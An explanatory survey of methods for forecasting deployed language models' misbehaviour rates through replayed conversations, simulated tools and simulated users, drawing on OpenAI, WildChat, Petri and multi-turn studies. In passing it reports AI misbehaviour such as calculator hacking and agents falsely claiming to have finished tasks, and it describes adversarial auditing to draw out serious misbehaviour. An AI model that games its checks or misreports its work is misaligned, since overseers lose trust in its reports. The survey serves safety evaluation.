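A forecast can be wrong because the new model will be given different contexts, or because the test doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use, such as how tools respond. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could distinguish these two causes by running GPT-5.4 on replays of its own conversations.

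| Rates compared | What differs between them |
|---|---|
| r(5.4 → 5.4) and r(5.4) | the test environment |
| r(5.4 → 5.2) and r(5.4 → 5.4) | the model whose deployment produced the contexts |
| r(5.4 → 5.2) and r(5.4) | both |

The second comparison measures the effect that matters here. The same model answers in the same test environment, first in contexts that another policy helped to bring about (off-policy) and then in contexts that it helped to bring about itself (on-policy). The full error is the product of the two parts:

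r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

If the contexts doubled a rate and the test environment halved it, the two effects would cancel, and the forecast would be exactly right by coincidence.

The largest errors came mainly from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a mismatch, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated the test answers and the software that serves real users.

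This is the best direct measurement of how much changing the contexts alters a deployed model's rate of misbehaviour. For neighbouring models in ordinary chat, the change altered no rate by more than about 2.5-fold. The comparison of agents A and B produced two splits between behaviour and inputs, and this measurement gives the one that changes behaviour first. The other would require GPT-5.2's answers in GPT-5.4's contexts.

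### What the 2.5-fold figure leaves open

The contexts being compared come from different periods as well as different models. GPT-5.2's are from December 2025 and January 2026, and GPT-5.4's are from two weeks in March 2026, so news, school terms and new features could all have changed what people asked. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between successive deployments, although OpenAI also changed its models' standing instructions during those periods. Chance also matters, because a rate of 1.3 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2's sample of about 200,000 conversations is only two or three cases. The effect of the policy could therefore be smaller than 2.5-fold, or larger if other changes offset it.

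The average effect over all contexts can also be much smaller than the effect in some of them. A user's opening message contains nothing the model wrote, so changing the model can affect it only by changing who uses the service and what they ask for. Suppose the change makes no difference in four-fifths of contexts and raises the rate 8.5-fold in the remaining fifth. If both groups started with the same rate, the overall rate rises by a factor of 0.8 + 0.2 × 8.5 = 2.5.

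Replay also simulates only one new answer. Suppose the old model refuses a request and the user gives up, while the new model complies and the user asks for something worse. The old model's log doesn't contain the second request, so the forecast can't include the new model's response to it. Such requests appear in GPT-5.4's own log, and so are included in r(5.4 → 5.4), but that log exists only after release. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. This fits the small effect of contexts in chat, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related models from the same developer, and users probably had similar conversations with both.

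The researchers caution that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a step change in what models can do. If a new model could access bank accounts and the old one couldn't, the old conversations would contain no examples of bank access to replay. Even without such a change, the method can miss rare failures. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, and OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. This sensitivity is far too low to confirm that a model meets the standard Carlsmith sets for dangerous inputs.

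### Replaying an agent's work

When an agent uses tools, a single turn can involve hundreds of actions, so replaying even one turn requires simulating the result of each action. The developer can't let the unreleased model act on live systems instead, because it might do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues tried to solve this with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex was running on GPT-5.4 in these records, and GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of each. A second language model simulated the tools. It had access to the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of online services. If GPT-5.5 ran a command that needed only the code, the simulator could run it on the copy and return the real result.

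Another model tested the simulation's realism by trying to pick out the real version of each turn from a pair, one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. When GPT-5.4 redid its own turns, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real records. For GPT-5.5, the simulation forecast higher rates in most categories.

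The original record helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path. If GPT-5.5 repeats one of GPT-5.4's commands, the simulator can return the recorded result, including a temporary fault that might provoke misbehaviour, but it may have to invent the result of anything GPT-5.4 never tried. The check on misbehaviour rates used the same model twice, so it covered the case where the paths should be most alike. The realism test used two models, but a simulated turn can look plausible and still contain the wrong result. In the example of P and Q, a simulator with only P's record would have to guess what is in the bank account, and Q would receive that guess as its next input.

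Tool use also makes the 2.5-fold figure harder to interpret. Williams and colleagues count unrealistic tool results as errors of the environment, but the model's own actions brought about those inputs. Both r(5.4 → 5.2) and r(5.4 → 5.4) use the simulated environment, so comparing them won't reveal whether it responds wrongly to the model's actions.

### Older conversations from strangers

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They used 100,000 of its conversations for each of three newer models. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would have the lower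 rate of a given misbehaviour, while guessing would be right in 50%.

Conversations from much older models thus make the forecasts worse, but not useless. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the older models, since WildChat also has different users and tasks and no recent events. Its contexts also contain little of the older models' writing. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that about 67% of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, so these contain at most one earlier answer before the new model responds.

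They also found that six categories they associate with agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, had errors about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. Short chats from 2023 contain few situations in which a model could misreport its work on a long task.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared the WildChat results with those from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which an automated auditor holds a long conversation with the tested model and tries to draw out serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models tested with both methods, the rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. This is surprising because WildChat uses short, ordinary chats with fixed histories, while Petri uses hostile conversations that depend partly on the model's own replies. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may reveal a general tendency that also governs serious misbehaviour, or that common faults, such as making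 things up, may largely determine Petri's overall scores. They don't know which explanation is right. The agreement is only between overall rankings, so the two methods could still disagree about which conversations go wrong.

### What an evaluation can hold fixed

Replay is only one of several ways to test a model on conversations. They differ in how much of the conversation the tested model can influence:

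| Method | User's messages | Model's earlier answers | Answer being judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a stock of answers | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Continuing a fixed conversation | fixed | fixed | from the tested model |
| Replaying only the user's messages | fixed | from the tested model | from the tested model |
| Talking to a simulated user | respond to the tested model | from the tested model | from the tested model |

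Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws a line between the first method and the rest. Many alignment datasets pair each prompt with two ready-made answers and record which is better. A model can score well at telling them apart and still write something worse than either, or ask a question where both answers simply comply. Let P be the distribution of prompts and answers when the model writes the answers, and Q the distribution in the dataset (these are not the two bookkeeping policies). If the loss from a bad answer lies between 0 and L, Razeghi proves that

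|average loss under P − average loss under Q| ≤ 2L × TV(P, Q)

where TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. For losses that are never negative, the bound also holds without the 2. So if a model asks for clarification on 30% of prompts, the dataset never does, and the two otherwise differ only by giving correspondingly fewer other answers, the average losses can differ by up to 0.3L.

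Razeghi calls evaluation under P on-policy, but both distributions use the same prompts, so his bound covers the change in answers but not the change in inputs. Deployment simulation is on-policy by his definition, because the new model writes the answer, but off-policy by the definition used for imitation learning, because another policy helped produce the context. The two definitions give different results after the first exchange, when the next prompt depends on the model's previous answer.

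### The same average from different conversations

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the last three methods directly in *TurnFlow*. Their simulated users keep adding demands during a conversation. In one scenario, a beginner wants an Excel sheet to track stock, then adds barcode scanning, live updates across several shops and demand forecasting, and finally asks for a timetable to build it all within a couple of months. A model passes if it recognises that this has become a major software project and rejects the timetable.

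On 200 matched cases, models passed 36.5% of the time with a responsive user, 35.0% with replayed user messages and 32.5% when they wrote only the last answer in a fixed conversation. These averages are close, but they alone don't show that replayed or fixed conversations measure the same thing as conversations with a responsive user.

Chen and colleagues then took scenarios in which one model had passed and another had failed, and gave one model the other's conversation. The table shows how often its own result changed to match:

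| What the model received | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Changes when a model reused its own conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the other model's user messages | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| the other model's whole conversation | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

In these scenarios, much of the difference between two models came from how they had reached the last question. Models often noticed early that the project was too big, but they conceded a little with each new demand until they were writing the timetable. A model is in a better position to refuse if the conversation it receives contains no such concessions.

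The table also shows that averages can stay the same while individual results change. If there were 100 scenarios in each direction, swapping whole conversations would turn about 62 failures into passes and 60 passes into failures, so the total would hardly change. These percentages apply only to scenarios on which two models disagreed, so they don't mean that half of all results depend on the history.

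This doesn't contradict the small effect of contexts in OpenAI's data. Chen and colleagues designed scenarios in which the right final answer depends on everything before it, and most requests to ChatGPT probably aren't like that. Williams and colleagues also compared rates, which would stay the same if one model's contexts caused as many new failures as they prevented. Comparing rates may be enough for forecasting how often something goes wrong, but not for practical alignment in the strict sense, which a single failure violates.

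### Editing only what the model wrote

Replacing a model's conversation with another model's changes both the user's messages and the earlier answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, changed only the answers. They split 627 tasks, such as writing code or solving maths problems, into pieces that a simulated user gave to five models over several turns. They then replayed the same user messages with all the model's earlier answers replaced by the word "Acknowledged" before the model wrote its final answer.

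Replacing the models' earlier answers with short text raised the average score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, over 2,973 conversations. Replacement text as long as the original answers gave nearly the same result, so the length of the history doesn't explain the gain. A model's earlier errors can make its later answers worse, but here the average harm from the models' own answers was small.

The effect was again larger in individual conversations. Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one earlier answer at a time and let the model rewrite everything after it. At least one replacement improved the final score in 63.7% of the conversations, though most replacements made no difference. Some of these improvements could be luck, because the conversations were chosen for their poor results and each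 had about six chances to improve. In a control with one of the models, Qwen3-14B, replacing an answer helped more than rerunning the conversation.

Li and colleagues note that their results do not include any effect that occurs through changes in the user's replies. A real user who received "Acknowledged" instead of an answer would not have continued with the same messages.

Other studies replace the model's earlier answers with correct ones, a method called *teacher forcing*. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) did this with nine models acting as air traffic controllers and found that the benefit depended strongly on the prompt. With one prompt, models that saw their own history drifted away from the real controller's transmissions within ten turns and never recovered, while those that saw the correct history stayed steady for all 36 turns. In one case, a model answered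 "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handover to another facility, but it handled the handover correctly when given the true history. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), which tests assistants that handle video and sound, found that correct histories can raise scores, though the increase is not always obvious. A developer who tested the air traffic models only with correct histories would have missed the drift that can occur in use, when a model sees its own earlier answers.

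Fixed test conversations also go out of date. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that ready-made conversations caused almost no failures in models released after the tests. Methods that adapted their messages to the tested model still produced the target behaviour in 45%, 19% and 77% of attempts on three tasks. These figures come from a deliberate search for failures, so they don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. But they show that a model can score almost perfectly on a fixed set just because the set targets older models' weaknesses.

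### When the user is simulated too

When each model holds its own conversation, it doesn't have to continue from another model's replies, but someone or something has to play the user. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses the same user simulator, instructions and settings for every tested model, with shared objectives for particular turns. The simulator chooses each message based on the conversation so far, so different models receive different messages even though they face the same environment.

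The result is only as good as the simulated user. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, separate the error from using another policy's histories from the error due to unrealistic users, and bound each. For unrealistic users, let δ_i be the average difference between the real and simulated users' responses at turn i, added up over all possible responses. In a conversation of H turns, numbered from 0, where the reward on each turn is between −R and R,

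|total reward with real users − total reward with simulated users| ≤ R × Σ (H − i)δ_i

The factor H − i appears because an unrealistic response at turn i can affect that turn and every later one. If δ_i is always 0.01, the bound is 0.01R for one turn and 0.55R for ten turns. The bound for another policy's histories has the same form, with the difference between the two policies' answers in place of δ_i. Both are worst-case bounds, so they don't show which error is larger in practice.

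Simulated users often agree too easily. If a model proposes a bad edit to a document, a real user may reject it and ask for another, while a simulated user may accept it. The tested model then never receives the complaint that would have been its next input. Wang and colleagues got better results by training models on conversations with simulated users than by training them on fixed histories. Results improved further when they first trained the simulator on real people's messages.

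Simulated users can also be unrealistically clear. *UserSWE* (2026) examined 13,530 real sessions with coding agents and found that only 19% began with a user who described the problem clearly and was right about its cause. In fewer than 1% of sessions, the user remained clear and correct for five turns on the same issue. Three of the four agents tested scored higher when the simulated user was always clear and correct. GPT-6 Astra gained the most, rising from 0.580 to 0.656, while Kimi K3 scored lower. An unrealistic user can therefore change the gap between two agents as well as their scores.

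Changing the language model that simulates the user may matter less than changing how the simulated user behaves. When Chen and colleagues swapped the simulating model but kept the rules for what the user reveals and when, no tested model's pass rate changed by more than 4%.

Some developers test models on both fixed and self-generated conversations. Anthropic reports that in conversations of several turns about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and the older Claude Opus 4.1 in 56%. It also has models take over real conversations that have already become concerning, to see whether they can correct course. A model that keeps conversations from going that way would seldom face such a conversation through its own behaviour, just as Waymo's system seldom causes the emergencies it faces as responder. The second test shows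 what the model would do if it faced one for another reason, for instance because a user switched to it halfway through a conversation with another model.
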